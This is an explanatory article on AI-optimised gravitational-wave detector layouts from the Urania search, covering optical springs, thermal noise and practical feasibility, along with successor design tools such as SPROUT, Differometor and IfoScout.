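The supernova design, which targets 200 to 1,000 Hz, has the same side-pumped transducer as the broadband design but keeps both outputs of the corner beamsplitter open. Carrier light therefore leaves the arms with the signal and provides the strong beam that the lightweight mirrors need. Bai and colleagues' amplifier needs a separate pump to provide that beam.

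Both outputs feed a ring cavity outside the arms. The ring contains a 17 m straight cavity with 10 g mirrors. The combined carrier and signal push these mirrors, and the mirrors' motion adds a larger copy of the signal to the light.

The ring also contains a 700 m filter cavity. The lightweight mirrors squeeze the light as well as amplifying the signal, and the angle of the squeezing varies with frequency, partly because the mirrors move less at higher frequencies. Krenn and colleagues explain that the filter cavity aligns this angle with the phase of the signal, which puts the signal in the quieter part of the light. Bai and colleagues include a 40 m filter cavity after their amplifier for a related reason. Their signal is amplified at low frequencies and appears in one component of the light, but at high frequencies it is hardly amplified and stays in the other component, so a readout with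 a fixed setting would miss part of the range.

The ring creates an optical spring by returning some of the signal to the interferometer. A mirror's motion changes the phase of the light, and by the time that light returns, part of the phase change has become a change in power, which alters the light's pressure on the mirror. *Squeezed-input, optical-spring, signal-recycled gravitational-wave detectors* describes this process for a LIGO-type layout.

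The spring forms only if the returning light has the right phase. Buonanno and Chen found that the spring's stiffness in a signal-recycled detector is proportional to the laser power and to sin 2φ, among other factors, where φ is the phase the carrier would gain on a one-way trip through the signal-recycling cavity. At φ = 0 or 90°, the mirrors' motion affects only the phase of the returning light, so there is no spring.

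Lightweight mirrors make it much easier to place the spring's resonance in the supernova range. For a resonance at 500 Hz, a 200 kg mirror needs a stiffness of about 2 billion newtons per metre, while a 10 g mirror needs about 100,000. Ten grams was the lowest mass the search allowed, so even lighter mirrors might have scored better.

### The test with infinitely heavy mirrors

Krenn and colleagues tested how much the design depends on light pressure by simulating it again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. The simulated gravitational wave still produced a signal, because Finesse applies the wave by stretching the gaps between the mirrors. With the original masses, the signal was about 1,000 times larger, while the quantum noise was only slightly higher.

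This differs from Bai and colleagues' amplifier, which increases the signal and the noise already in the beam by the same factor. The optical spring that Buonanno and Chen studied has the same advantage near its resonance and adds hardly any noise. *Scaling law in signal recycled laser-interferometer gravitational-wave detectors* compares it to a mechanical spring at absolute zero.

Most of the 1,000-fold amplification makes up for a layout that would otherwise respond very weakly. Urania's best supernova design is at most four times as sensitive as the optimised baseline, so without light pressure the simplified version would be much worse than the baseline, probably by a factor of a hundred or more at the frequencies where the full amplification applies.

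The test also doesn't separate the effect of the 10 g mirrors from the effect of the heavier ones, because the team changed all the masses at once. The 10 g mirrors are probably responsible for most of the amplification, since they move much more easily. Fixing only those two mirrors in the simulation would show whether they are.

On its web page about Urania, Caltech Experimental Gravity instead attributes the design's performance to interference between several cavities, which suppresses radiation-pressure noise. This may contribute, but it can't be the main reason. Making the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation removed radiation-pressure noise but made the detector far less sensitive.

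### The neutron-star design

Krenn and colleagues call the neutron-star design "the most unintuitive of the three". In the broadband and supernova designs, both lasers shine directly into the arm cavities, but in the neutron-star design, one laser enters through a recycling mirror at the end of the layout. A short cavity with 10 g mirrors and a 100 m filter cavity outside the arms enhance the signal in the target range of 800 to 3,000 Hz.

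Amplification is harder at these frequencies because the mirrors have less time to move before the push reverses. A given force moves a mirror only one-sixteenth as far at 2,000 Hz as at 500 Hz. With the reference values for power and transmission, Bai and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 1.7 for 10 g mirrors at 2,000 Hz. The neutron-star design therefore needs either much more power or a resonance, and Krenn and colleagues say it uses a resonance. An optical spring that resonates with a 10 g mirror at 2,000 Hz needs a stiffness of about 1.6 million newtons per metre. This is 16 times the stiffness needed at 500 Hz, but less than a thousandth of what a 200 kg mirror would need at 500 Hz.

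The team identified what the two external cavities do but did not explain why moving one of the lasers helps. Perhaps the move lets more of its light reach the 10 g mirrors. To test this, the team could move the laser back to an arm, re-tune the other settings and compare the results. Krenn and colleagues also ran the infinite-mass test on this design and plotted the outcome, but discuss only the supernova result.

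Simplifying the neutron-star design by hand halved its sensitivity. The lost sensitivity must have come from parts or settings that the team removed or changed, but the preprint doesn't say which, so even a full explanation of the simplified design would not account for the best neutron-star result.

Krenn said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". That task is unfinished for the neutron-star design. Klimesch argues in the abstract of a May 2026 talk that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand such designs.

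### Earlier optical-spring proposals

Physicists had been considering using light as a spring in gravitational-wave detectors since at least the 1990s. Braginsky, Gorodetsky and Khalili proposed the "optical bar" in 1997. As *Low pumping energy mode of the "optical bars"/"optical lever" topologies* describes it, the mirrors at the ends of the two arms form cavities with a third mirror between them. When a gravitational wave moves the end mirrors, light pressure moves the third mirror too, and a small separate interferometer measures its position.

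A later version, described in Khalili's *The "optical lever" intracavity readout scheme for gravitational-wave antennae*, adds a mirror to each arm to form arm cavities. The third mirror then moves further than the end mirrors, like the long end of a lever. With the best settings, it moves √(M/2m) times as far as the end mirrors in an ordinary detector, where M is the mass of an end mirror and m that of the third mirror. For masses of 200 kg and 10 g, the factor is 100. Khalili notes that the larger motion alone does not beat the standard quantum limit, because the limit for the lighter mirror is higher by the same factor. But it does allow a less sensitive sensor and makes other kinds of noise matter less, which is also the benefit of amplifying a signal before the readout.

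Khalili's layout also shares features with Urania's side-pumped transducer. It has two arm cavities in an L shape, linked by a partly transparent mirror, and light enters through slightly transparent end mirrors. However, the linking mirror returns most of the light to the arm it came from, while Urania's corner beamsplitter sends most of it into the other arm. The preprint does not cite Khalili's proposal.

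In Buonanno and Chen's calculation for a signal-recycled LIGO, the quantum noise fell below the standard quantum limit by about a factor of two, over a band about as wide as its central frequency. The main differences between these proposals and Urania's supernova design are:

| Design | Lightweight mirrors | Light acts back on the arms | Signal readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical bar or lever | One, between the arms | Yes | Separate position sensor |
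| Signal-recycled LIGO | None | Yes | Main output |
| Bai and colleagues' amplifier | In two rings after the interferometer | No, apart from stray light | Main output, after amplification |
| Supernova design | In a cavity inside an external ring | Yes | Main output, after amplification |

The supernova design combines lightweight mirrors outside the arms, as in Bai and colleagues' amplifier, with the returning signal that Buonanno and Chen studied. Krenn and colleagues call it a "new generalization of optical springs" and cite Buonanno and Chen and a 1999 paper by Braginsky and Khalili for the earlier use of such springs in LIGO's standard layout. The description seems fair, because physicists knew the main ingredients but none of these earlier proposals combines them in this way.

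It is unclear whether the lightweight mirrors would remain stable. Light takes time to respond to a mirror's motion, so an optical spring can push the mirror in the direction it is already moving and make the oscillation grow. *Observation of an Optical Spring in a Robustly Controlled Signal-Recycled Michelson Interferometer* warns that this effect may become severe in stronger springs, which would then need active damping. Finesse calculates a steady response, and the equations can give one even for a detector that would be unstable in practice, so a good sensitivity curve is not evidence of stability. Krenn and colleagues say detailed study is still needed to determine whether the designs can be controlled.

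## Whether the designs could be built

Urania's main score counted only quantum noise and laser fluctuations. Krenn and colleagues later calculated thermal noise for the three designs they had simplified by hand. The Detector Zoo also includes some designs that beat Voyager even when the score includes thermal and seismic noise.

The simulation also gave every beam one ideal shape, ignored how heat distorts mirrors, and treated each mirror as a free, rigid mass. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists further omissions, including noise from the mirrors' suspensions and alignment system, and parametric instability, in which the light in an arm makes a mirror vibrate. On its web page *LIGO Voyager*, the group predicts about 65 unstable vibrations for that project's mirrors. Urania's designs allow similar power in the arms, but nobody has published a count for them. LIGO scientists have damped one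 such vibration with electrodes.

These omissions matter because working detectors have more noise than their designers calculate. Capote's noise budget for LIGO Hanford, in *Ground-based Gravitational-wave Detectors* (2026), includes beam jitter and the length and alignment control systems, and she notes that some of the noise has no known source. Sun, Kuns and colleagues report in *LIGO A♯* (2026) that LIGO has not yet reached the sensitivity planned for Advanced LIGO between 10 and 50 Hz. Much of the improvement predicted for Urania's broadband design is at these low frequencies.

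### Thermal noise and wide beams

Most of the thermal noise in a cold silicon detector comes from the mirrors' coatings. Each small patch of coating moves independently, so a wider beam averages over more patches and measures less noise. The noise is inversely proportional to the beam's radius, w. In a cavity with two identical mirrors, the radius at the mirrors is given by

w² = λL / (π√(1 − g²)), where g = 1 − L/R

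Here λ is the wavelength, L the length of the cavity and R the mirrors' radius of curvature. The beam is wider in a longer cavity because light spreads as it travels. The stability factor, g, describes how well the mirrors refocus the light. The beam stays in the cavity if g is between −1 and 1, and escapes past the mirrors' edges if g is outside that range. The beam becomes very wide when g is close to either limit.

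After simplifying the designs, Krenn and colleagues found that the short cavities with lightweight mirrors had unacceptably high thermal noise, so they raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised the designs again. They assumed g = 0.9 for most cavities, 0.99 for the neutron-star design's 100 m filter cavity and 0.999 for the short cavities. At Voyager's wavelength, the formula gives:

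| Cavity | Length | g | Beam radius | Coating noise per mirror (arm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 4 km | 0.9 | 7.6 cm | 1 |
| Filter cavity, neutron-star design | 100 m | 0.99 | 2.1 cm | 3.6 |
| Lightweight mirrors, supernova design | 17 m | 0.999 | 1.6 cm | 4.9 |
| Shortest allowed after the change | 5 m | 0.999 | 8.4 mm | 9 |
| Shortest allowed before the change | 10 cm | 0.999 | 1.2 mm | 64 |

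The last column compares the apparent motion of the mirrors' surfaces, assuming the same coating and temperature. How much that motion harms the detector also depends on how much the signal has been amplified by the time it reaches the mirror. Krenn and colleagues gave every mirror the coating of Voyager's end mirrors. This is cautious because a more transparent mirror needs fewer coating layers and so produces less noise.

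The high values of g are a less cautious choice. Tilting one mirror of the 17 m cavity by a millionth of a radian moves the beam on that mirror by about 0.08 mm if g is 0.9, but by 8.5 mm, more than half the beam's radius, if g is 0.999. Krenn and colleagues point to an experiment that kept a short cavity stable even closer to the limit, at g = −0.999962, but this does not show that such cavities can work with suspended 10 g mirrors and intense light. Defects in the coating may also limit the beam's width before stability does, according to *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026).

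A wide beam also needs a wide mirror. A mirror has to be nearly 8 cm across to catch all but 5 millionths of a beam with a radius of 1.6 cm. A 10 g silicon mirror of that width would be only about 1 mm thick. A disc this thin would bend and vibrate easily, and the simulation does not include bending.

### How much of the advantage remains

Krenn and colleagues plot each simplified design's thermal noise alongside its quantum noise, but they do not report how much the design improves on the baseline when both are included. Their results suggest that thermal noise affects the three designs differently.

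The broadband design probably loses the most to thermal noise, which comes mainly from its arms. Krenn and colleagues write that the design needs better coatings to benefit fully from its improvement at low frequencies. The beams in its arms would be about as wide as Voyager's, so both detectors would have roughly the same thermal noise. If this noise is half as large as the baseline's quantum noise at some frequency, a 4.2-fold reduction in quantum noise only doubles the detector's overall sensitivity there. If the two noises are equal, sensitivity improves by a factor of 1.4. When Krenn and colleagues include thermal noise, the unsimplified broadband layout still reaches further than Voyager for mergers of lighter black holes.

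In the supernova design, too, the arms produce most of the thermal noise once the short cavity is lengthened. The 10 g mirrors are therefore no longer the main thermal problem, if g = 0.999 is achievable. But the unsimplified design was on average only 1.6 times as sensitive as the baseline, so even moderate thermal noise could remove much of that advantage.

The neutron-star design should keep the largest share of its advantage because quantum noise dominates in its range of 800 to 3,000 Hz. Coating noise falls as frequency rises, while shot noise becomes more important. However, simplifying the layout has already halved the design's sensitivity, leaving an average gain of about 2.

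Caltech Experimental Gravity is more optimistic, writing that all three designs have thermal noise comparable to Voyager's or lower, and that this noise stays below the quantum noise. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that the broadband design needs better coatings. Krenn and colleagues cite experiments in which silicon-based coatings performed much better than existing ones, but those results may not carry over to full-size mirrors. Sun and colleagues still describe coating noise as a major challenge for LIGO in 2026.

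### How precisely the parts must be made

Manufacturers can't make a mirror with exactly the transmission or mass that a program specifies. To find out how much this matters, Krenn and colleagues changed one setting at a time in each simplified design, first by 1 per cent up and down and then by 0.1 per cent. After each change they adjusted the settings that operators could alter in a finished instrument, such as laser power, squeezing and phases.

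The results are reported as changes in the base-10 logarithm of the sensitivity, averaged over the target range. A worsening of 0.2 means the noise has risen by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. By the cube law, the detector would detect a quarter as many events.

Recalibration made up for most of the changes, but a few settings were critical. Caltech Experimental Gravity says some beamsplitters must be precise to about 0.1 per cent, while other parts can be off by 10 per cent. At 0.1 per cent precision, a beamsplitter meant to transmit 4.8 per cent of the light, like the one at the corner of the broadband design, would have to transmit between 4.795 and 4.805 per cent.

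In a real detector, every part would be slightly off at once, so the team also changed all the settings at random and recalibrated. They did this 100 times for each design at each of three sizes of error: one part in 1,000, in 10,000 and in 100,000. For a 4 km arm, these are errors of 4 m, 40 cm and 4 cm. The designs clearly lost sensitivity, but Krenn and colleagues judged them "not unreasonably sensitive to parameter changes". They did not say how large a loss would be unreasonable.

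The tests are encouraging about lengths and masses, which engineers can measure accurately, but less informative about optical losses. A 1 per cent change turns a loss of 5 millionths into 5.05 millionths, whereas a real mirror could easily lose twice as much as planned. The beams must also have the right width and curvature to enter each new cavity. If 1 per cent of the light has the wrong shape, the detector may lose 2,000 times as much light entering a cavity as it would at a mirror with a loss of 5 millionths.

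The Faraday isolators could add further losses. Krenn and colleagues suggest building each one from a polarising beamsplitter with a Faraday rotator at every port, so light would pass through two rotators and a beamsplitter each time. Tests with larger losses at these points would be a better check of whether the designs are practical than more tests with 0.1 per cent changes.

Recalibration also corrects only fixed errors. In a working detector, ground motion and heat keep changing the distances between the mirrors, and a control system has to correct these changes continuously without adding noise. Krenn and colleagues did not simulate such a system. They suggest mounting groups of parts on shared suspended platforms, which is possible because many of the distances in the simplified designs can be very short.

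### Keeping two lasers in step

LIGO uses a single laser, so a fluctuation in the laser's phase reaches the beamsplitter from both arms and largely cancels at the dark port. In the side-pumped layout, which uses two lasers, a fluctuation in one laser has no matching fluctuation in the other arm to cancel it, and it can be mistaken for a change in the first arm's length.

Krenn and colleagues therefore call for "exceptionally high-quality phase-locking" between the lasers, which might be difficult with current technology. The arm cavities would help by smoothing out rapid fluctuations, because a laser has to shine for many round trips before it noticeably changes the light stored in them. The preprint has no calculation of how accurate the locking would have to be.

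As an alternative, Krenn and colleagues propose splitting the light of a single laser near the corner and steering the two beams into the arms with extra mirrors. Both beams then share the laser's fluctuations, as in LIGO. But if the light still enters at the far ends of the arms, each beam must first travel about 4 km to get there. Any difference between those two paths would shift the beams' relative phase, so operators would have to control that difference. This could cancel the layout's advantage of having one fewer length to control than LIGO.

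### Cooling a 10-gram mirror

Voyager's mirrors can lose heat only by radiating it, because a cooling pipe would carry vibrations to them. Each mirror has about one square metre of surface to radiate from. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that radiative cooling will be a challenge for designs that combine small mirrors with high power.

A rough calculation suggests that the thin 10 g disc described above could not stay at 123 kelvin under the laser power the search allowed. At that temperature, even a perfectly black surface radiates only 13 watts per square metre. The disc has a surface of about 93 square centimetres, counting both sides, so it can radiate at most 0.12 watts. If its coating absorbs one millionth of the light, as Voyager's designers allow, the cavity can hold no more than about 120 kilowatts. The search allowed 3.5 megawatts, which would deposit 3.5 watts in the coating.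 To radiate that much, the disc would have to warm to about 285 kelvin, close to room temperature. It would then lose the main benefit of cold silicon, its near-zero thermal expansion.

Krenn and colleagues suggest optical refrigeration, in which a material absorbs laser light and emits light of slightly higher energy, carrying heat away. They cite a 2022 study, co-authored by Adhikari and Drori, of this method for an optomechanical amplifier. Coatings that absorb less light would also help. The broadband design avoids the problem because it has no lightweight mirrors.

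### Whether they would fit into LIGO

Krenn and colleagues write that most of the designs would not require extreme changes to LIGO's sites or new vacuum tubes kilometres long. They also report some improved designs that resemble LIGO's present layout and could serve as upgrades sooner.

The claim is reasonable for the arms, since the search limited every path to 4 km. The filter cavities are harder to fit, because LIGO's existing one is 300 m long, while the supernova design needs 700 m and the broadband design 3 km. A 3 km cavity would probably have to share a vacuum tube with one of the arms, as Kimble and colleagues proposed for their output filters. The side-pumped layout would also need a high-quality laser at the far end of each arm, or a way to bring light there.

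The mirrors' weight may be a larger obstacle. The search allowed mirrors as heavy as Voyager's. Sun and colleagues, who include Adhikari, write that going far beyond 105 kg would require the isolation system to carry more weight, which they call a major endeavour. A design with 200 kg mirrors would therefore need substantial work even if it kept the existing buildings and vacuum tubes.

### Prototypes

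There appears to be no prototype of a complete Urania design or of the side-pumped transducer with its two lasers. The closest experiment is the tabletop amplifier with a gram-scale silicon resonator, which tests the principle behind the lightweight mirrors but not Urania's arrangement of them.

Researchers are testing some of the technology that the designs share with detectors that have conventional layouts. Caltech Experimental Gravity describes a Stanford experiment from 2017 that cooled silicon mirrors while keeping their vibrations very low. In June, the team at ETpathfinder, a 10 m prototype in Maastricht, was preparing to install its first cold mirror tower, with two 3 kg silicon mirrors at 15 kelvin (ETpathfinder, 2026). A report by the LIGO Scientific Collaboration also mentions Mariner, a prototype for Voyager. UC Riverside (2025) reports that researchers have used a 40 kg LIGO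 mirror to test a device that addresses heat distortion by correcting the shape of the light.

### Voyager and the next LIGO upgrades

Voyager is still a research project. Caltech Experimental Gravity calls it LIGO's planned next major upgrade, but the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Report of the LSC Post-O5 Study Group* recommends A♯ (pronounced "A sharp") as the baseline instead. A♯ uses room-temperature glass mirrors and LIGO's current laser wavelength, so its technology is closer to ready.

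Voyager's group says that no laser near 2,000 nanometres yet meets all the project's requirements. Commercial lasers reach about 100 watts, but none has combined more than 200 watts with low enough noise. The broadband design uses two 36-watt lasers, so its power would be easier to achieve, but Krenn and colleagues assumed noise as low as that of LIGO's present lasers.

Photodetectors are a more serious problem for that design. The group says the type available at this wavelength is about 80 per cent efficient, so about a fifth of the signal light is lost. This loss especially harms the design's variational readout. In the earlier example with K = 10 and no squeezed light, an 80 per cent efficient detector reduces the improvement in strain noise from tenfold to about twofold. Caltech researchers are trying to convert the light to about 800 nanometres, where silicon detectors are much more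 efficient.

The plans for American detectors compare as follows:

| | A+ | A♯ | Voyager | Cosmic Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 4 km | 4 km | 4 km | 40 km and 20 km |
| Arm mirrors | 40 kg | 105 kg | 200 kg | 440 kg |
| Temperature | Room | Room | 123 K | Room |
| Wavelength | 1,064 nm | 1,064 nm | 2,000 nm | 1,064 nm |
| Power in each arm | 0.55 MW | 1.5 MW | 3 MW | 1.5 MW |
| Status in 2026 | Upgrade for the next observing run | Planned for the early 2030s | Technology under development | Early design |

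According to Sun and colleagues, the fifth observing run will begin in the late 2020s and should bring LIGO to A+ sensitivity, nearly twice that of the fourth run. The A♯ upgrade would follow and detect four to eight times as many mergers as A+. Its main changes are heavier mirrors, better suspensions and coatings, more light and stronger squeezing, none of which requires a new topology.

A♯ could also compete modestly with Urania's neutron-star design. Making the signal-recycling mirror more reflective would widen the detector's bandwidth from 450 to 3,400 Hz and make it more sensitive to the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, but less sensitive at middle frequencies. Sun and colleagues still expect that measuring the aftermath reliably will require the next generation of observatories.

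David Shoemaker described the status of Cosmic Explorer, the project planned for the United States, on 3 September 2026, the day after Nature published the review. According to his slides (Shoemaker 2026, *Cosmic Explorer*), the first detector would be a scaled-up LIGO, because such a large investment has to work quickly and with little risk. He lists new topologies and AI among the ideas for later detectors. The buildings are planned to last 50 years, so later detectors could use them too.

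Construction is still some way off. The Cosmic Explorer project has delivered a preliminary report on possible sites to the National Science Foundation. *Site Evaluation and Cost Estimation for Cosmic Explorer* (2025) gives 2028 as the expected date for a final report with a short list. Engineers at Hanford are preparing to test a cheaper way of building the vacuum tubes on a 120 m section, according to the project's funding page. They plan to finish installing the section in January 2028. Shoemaker reports that the grant renewal proposals submitted in autumn 2025 brought partial funding for the site search and the core project, but none for optical design.

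## Faster design tools that followed Urania

Urania's search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, largely because Finesse runs on ordinary processors and provides no gradients. Since 2025, researchers have published at least five tools that speed up parts of the design process or extend it to new questions. None has yet led to a published layout that beats Urania's best.

### The cost of a gradient

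Estimating gradients from repeated Finesse simulations becomes much slower as the grid grows. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues optimised 256 designs on 256 processor cores for five days at each of three grid sizes. Their totals give the cost of one downhill step for one design:

| Grid | Settings | Simulations per step | Time per simulation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 29 | 30 | 0.2 s | 6 s |
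| 2×2 | 85 | 86 | 0.6 s | 50 s |
| 3×3 | 169 | 170 | 1.2 s | 3 min 17 s |

The 3×3 grid has about six times as many settings as the 1×1 grid, but a step takes 33 times as long.

Automatic differentiation avoids the repeated simulations. A simulation is a long chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and the slope of each one is known. Suppose the loss is u², where u = 3x + y and x and y are settings. The slope of the loss is 2u with respect to u, so it is 6u with respect to x and 2u with respect to y. The program calculates 2u once and uses it for both settings. Working backwards through the whole chain like this gives every slope, usually with about as much computation as a few simulations, however many settings there are. Neural networks are trained with the same method, so fast software for it is widely available.

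### SPROUT: a network that imitates Finesse

SPROUT, which Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues published in November 2025, trains a neural network to imitate Finesse. The network takes a grid's settings and predicts the sensitivity at each frequency and the light power at each part. It supplies gradients automatically and runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once. One GPU can perform an optimization step on 20,000 designs of the 3×3 grid in less than 0.3 seconds.

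The network processes the grid in overlapping pieces, each containing two neighbouring parts and the pair of mirrors between them. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then relates the pieces to one another. Neural networks tend to learn smooth relationships first, but here changing one setting can change the output by up to ten orders of magnitude. The team therefore passes the settings through sine functions at the start, which helps the network represent sharp changes.

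SPROUT first trains a network on a million random designs. It then uses the network to optimise 200,000 designs for 16,384 steps each and saves five stages of every search. Finesse evaluates the resulting million designs, and SPROUT adds them to the training data and retrains the network. The team ran five such rounds.

Checking designs with Finesse is essential because if the network wrongly rates some kind of design as excellent, the optimiser will favour it. The Finesse results reveal the error and help train the next network. Even the first network, trained only on random designs, most of which broke the power limits, led to valid designs far more sensitive than any of its training examples.

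Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues compared SPROUT with direct optimisation in Finesse. The sensitivities below are geometric means from 1 Hz to 10 kHz, in strain per square root of a hertz:

| | 1×1 grid | 2×2 grid | 3×3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10⁻²⁰, Finesse alone | 1 h 10 min | 6 h 5 min | 32 h 15 min |
| Time to reach 10⁻²⁰, SPROUT | 54 min | 1 h 50 min | 3 h 24 min |
| Simulations to reach 10⁻²⁰, Finesse alone | 5.5 million | 9.6 million | 25.6 million |
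| Simulations to reach 10⁻²⁰, SPROUT | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Best sensitivity, Finesse alone (5 days) | 2.25 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.68 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Best sensitivity, SPROUT (9 to 26 hours) | 1.07 × 10⁻²³ | 7.56 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7.92 × 10⁻²⁴ |

SPROUT's speed advantage in reaching the target grew with the size of the grid, from 1.3 times as fast on the 1×1 grid to 9.5 times as fast on the 3×3 grid. It needed 2.2 million simulations in every case because it runs them in batches of 1.1 million, including a tenth for testing. The first batch is random, and SPROUT uses the second to check the first network's proposals.

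SPROUT's reported times may be too low. For the 3×3 grid, they include 1 hour 23 minutes of simulation, but 2.2 million simulations of 1.2 seconds each would keep 256 cores busy for about 2 hours 46 minutes. The shorter time fits a single batch of simulations. Counting both batches would raise the total to about 4 hours 47 minutes, making SPROUT about seven times as fast as Finesse alone. On the 1×1 grid, its advantage would almost disappear. SPROUT used 11 GPU nodes in addition to the processor cores, so the number of simulations is a fairer comparison than the time.

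After the full runs, SPROUT's best 3×3 design was about 210 times as sensitive as the one from direct optimisation. But the best result in the table comes from Finesse alone on the smallest grid, a single cell, and is 3.5 times as sensitive as SPROUT's best 3×3 design. A 3×3 grid can imitate a single cell, so a thorough search of it should find a design about as sensitive. Either the team ruled out the better design by fixing the beamsplitters' orientations and the photodetector's position in advance, or SPROUT missed it.

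The direct search was also simpler than Urania. It started from 256 random designs, with no shared pool and no step for deleting parts, so the comparison does not show how much faster SPROUT is than Urania.

SPROUT found better designs than the method it was compared with on the two larger grids, but it did not find a gravitational-wave detector better than those physicists already had. The test grids contained only lasers, mirrors, beamsplitters and a photodetector, without squeezed light or Faraday isolators. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they would need other components and topologies to match the best detectors. Each network also works for only one set of discrete choices, so a new layout needs a new network and more than a million new simulations.

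### Differometor: a simulator with gradients

Differometor computes gradients without a neural network or training data. Klimesch, Drori, Adhikari and Krenn rewrote the core of Finesse in JAX, a software library that differentiates programs automatically and can run them on GPUs. Differometor solves the same kind of equations as Finesse. Artificial Scientist Lab shows that Differometor's sensitivity curves for a simplified Advanced LIGO closely agree with those from Finesse.

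According to the lab, optimisation with Differometor on a GPU can be up to 160 times as fast as with Finesse on an ordinary processor. Most of the speedup probably comes from the way Differometor computes gradients, which avoids some 170 extra simulations per step. A single evaluation does not seem to be dramatically faster, although the available timings are for different hardware and grids. The *Differometor Benchmark* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists about half a second for one evaluation of a 3×3 grid on an A100, a powerful GPU. Finesse took 1.2 seconds on one processor core for Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues' simpler 3×3 grid.

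A trained SPROUT network can still move 20,000 designs one step in less time than Differometor needs to evaluate a single design. But its predictions are approximate, and each needs to be checked. Differometor is more convenient for trying a new layout because it doesn't require running a million simulations first.

Differometor is faster than Finesse but models a narrower range of physics. Armezzani and colleagues list the shape of the light beams among the things that only Finesse can model. Finesse also covers poorly matched beams and control systems. Differometor treats light as plane waves, which have no edges and never spread. Urania's search made a similar simplification, so replacing Finesse with Differometor sacrifices little in the search itself. Physicists would still need Finesse, or something like it, to check whether imperfect beams would spoil the winning design.

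Klimesch and Krenn also propose using detector design to test optimisation algorithms in general. The benchmark built on Differometor does this by giving every algorithm the same problem. It can also impose the same limit on time or evaluations, and it records whether a design stays within the power limits. It includes dozens of methods, among them gradient descent, evolutionary algorithms and simple random search.

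A loss below zero in this benchmark means that a design is more sensitive than Voyager on average. The PyPI page calls this "very difficult" when the program keeps Voyager's layout and respects the power limits, but "hard but doable" in the 3×3 grid. The difference supports Krenn and colleagues' view that a better topology can achieve more than better settings. The page does not present a design that scores below zero or say how far below zero anyone has got.

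Differometor's published results so far show faster optimisation. Its example that beats Voyager has no power limits, so it does not count as a better detector.

### Graph neural networks for realistic beams

*Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (Kannan, Papalexakis and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, finding designs that tolerate errors in mirror curvature. Mirrors never have exactly the right curvature, and light with the wrong shape leaks out of a cavity or fails to enter it. Finding a design that tolerates these errors takes thousands of detailed simulations. Urania's layouts have not yet undergone this kind of test.

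The team represents an interferometer as a graph, a set of points with connections between them. Each mirror becomes four points, for the incoming and outgoing light on each side. Each point stores a mirror's reflectivity and curvature, and each connection stores a length and a refractive index. In each layer of the neural network, every point receives information from its neighbours, so information can travel along 20 connections in 20 layers. The network then predicts the light power at each point. A term in its training loss penalises predictions that violate the conservation of energy.

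The training data came from Finesse, and the tests covered three layouts: a single cavity, two coupled cavities, and an arm cavity coupled to a signal-recycling cavity. The network learned from 20,000 examples of the first layout and 4,000 of the third, but none of the second. Because power ranges from milliwatts to kilowatts, it predicts the logarithm of the power. If the reported errors are in natural logarithms, they mean:

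| Layout | Training examples | Average error | Typical factor by which the power is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cavity | 20,000 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Arm and signal-recycling cavity | 4,000 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Two coupled cavities | 0 | 3.01 | 20 |

Predictions for the unseen layout are too poor to guide a search for new topologies. A separate test of the network's depth gives a much smaller error for that layout, 0.71 (a factor of two), and the paper does not explain the difference. However, the network needs only a few thousand examples to learn a complicated layout. With 4,000 examples of the arm and recycling cavity, it did almost as well as one trained on 24,000.

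A second network predicts how the light's intensity varies across the beam. It assumes the beam is round, so it only has to learn how the intensity changes from the centre outwards. Neither network predicts quantum noise or the response to a gravitational wave, so they cannot calculate the strain sensitivity that Urania minimises.

The headline speed-up of 815 times is close to the power network's advantage over SIS, a slower simulation program than Finesse. A single simulation took 14.9 seconds with SIS, 2.9 seconds with Finesse and 0.018 seconds with the network, which makes the network about 160 times as fast as Finesse. The advantage was only a factor of three in a complete optimisation of a single cavity, where the time fell from 171 to 54 seconds. Kannan and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to convert each Finesse model into a graph, a step they had not tried to speed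 up.

Both searches found the same best cavity, so the network made the search faster without improving the result. The team expects the network to be most useful for discarding poor designs early, so that only the rest have to be run through the accurate simulator.

### IfoScout: where to put the detectors

IfoScout, which Lanchares and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps LIGO's basic layout and chooses the position, orientation and arm length of several detectors at once. Urania did not choose where to put an observatory. The team tested IfoScout on two sites in the Spanish countryside that nobody is considering for a real observatory.

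Gradients help little with a map because an arm either crosses a road or does not. The first stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to higher rewards. The corner and the end of one arm define each L-shaped detector. The program can move either point in four directions, by a small or a large step, or leave both where they are, which gives 17 possible actions per detector.

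The reward increases with arm length and decreases with road crossings, tunnels and bridges. Running an arm through a village, a nature reserve or a river brings a severe penalty. Another part of the reward favours an angle of 45° between the two detectors, a compromise between locating individual events in the sky and detecting the faint background of many unresolved ones.

After two million training steps, the researchers picked three of the proposed networks, moved some detectors by up to 500 m and passed them to the second stage. This uses AutoGrav, a differentiable version of an existing program for calculating detector noise. AutoGrav adjusts the curvature of the mirrors and the length of the arms by gradient descent, starting from Advanced LIGO. The range below is the approximate distance at which each detector could register a merger of two neutron stars, in megaparsecs (one megaparsec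 is about 3.3 million light years):

| Detector | Length of each arm | Tunnels | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced LIGO | 4 km | – | 195 |
| LIGO A+ | 4 km | – | 347 |
| First network, site 1 | 12 km | 10.6 km | 696 |
| First network, site 2 | 7.5 km | – | 449 |
| Second network, site 1 | 15 km | 13.5 km | 843 |
| Second network, site 2 | 8 km | – | 477 |
| Third network, site 1 | 22 km | 26.3 km | 1,160 |
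| Third network, site 2 | 9.5 km | 8.5 km | 564 |

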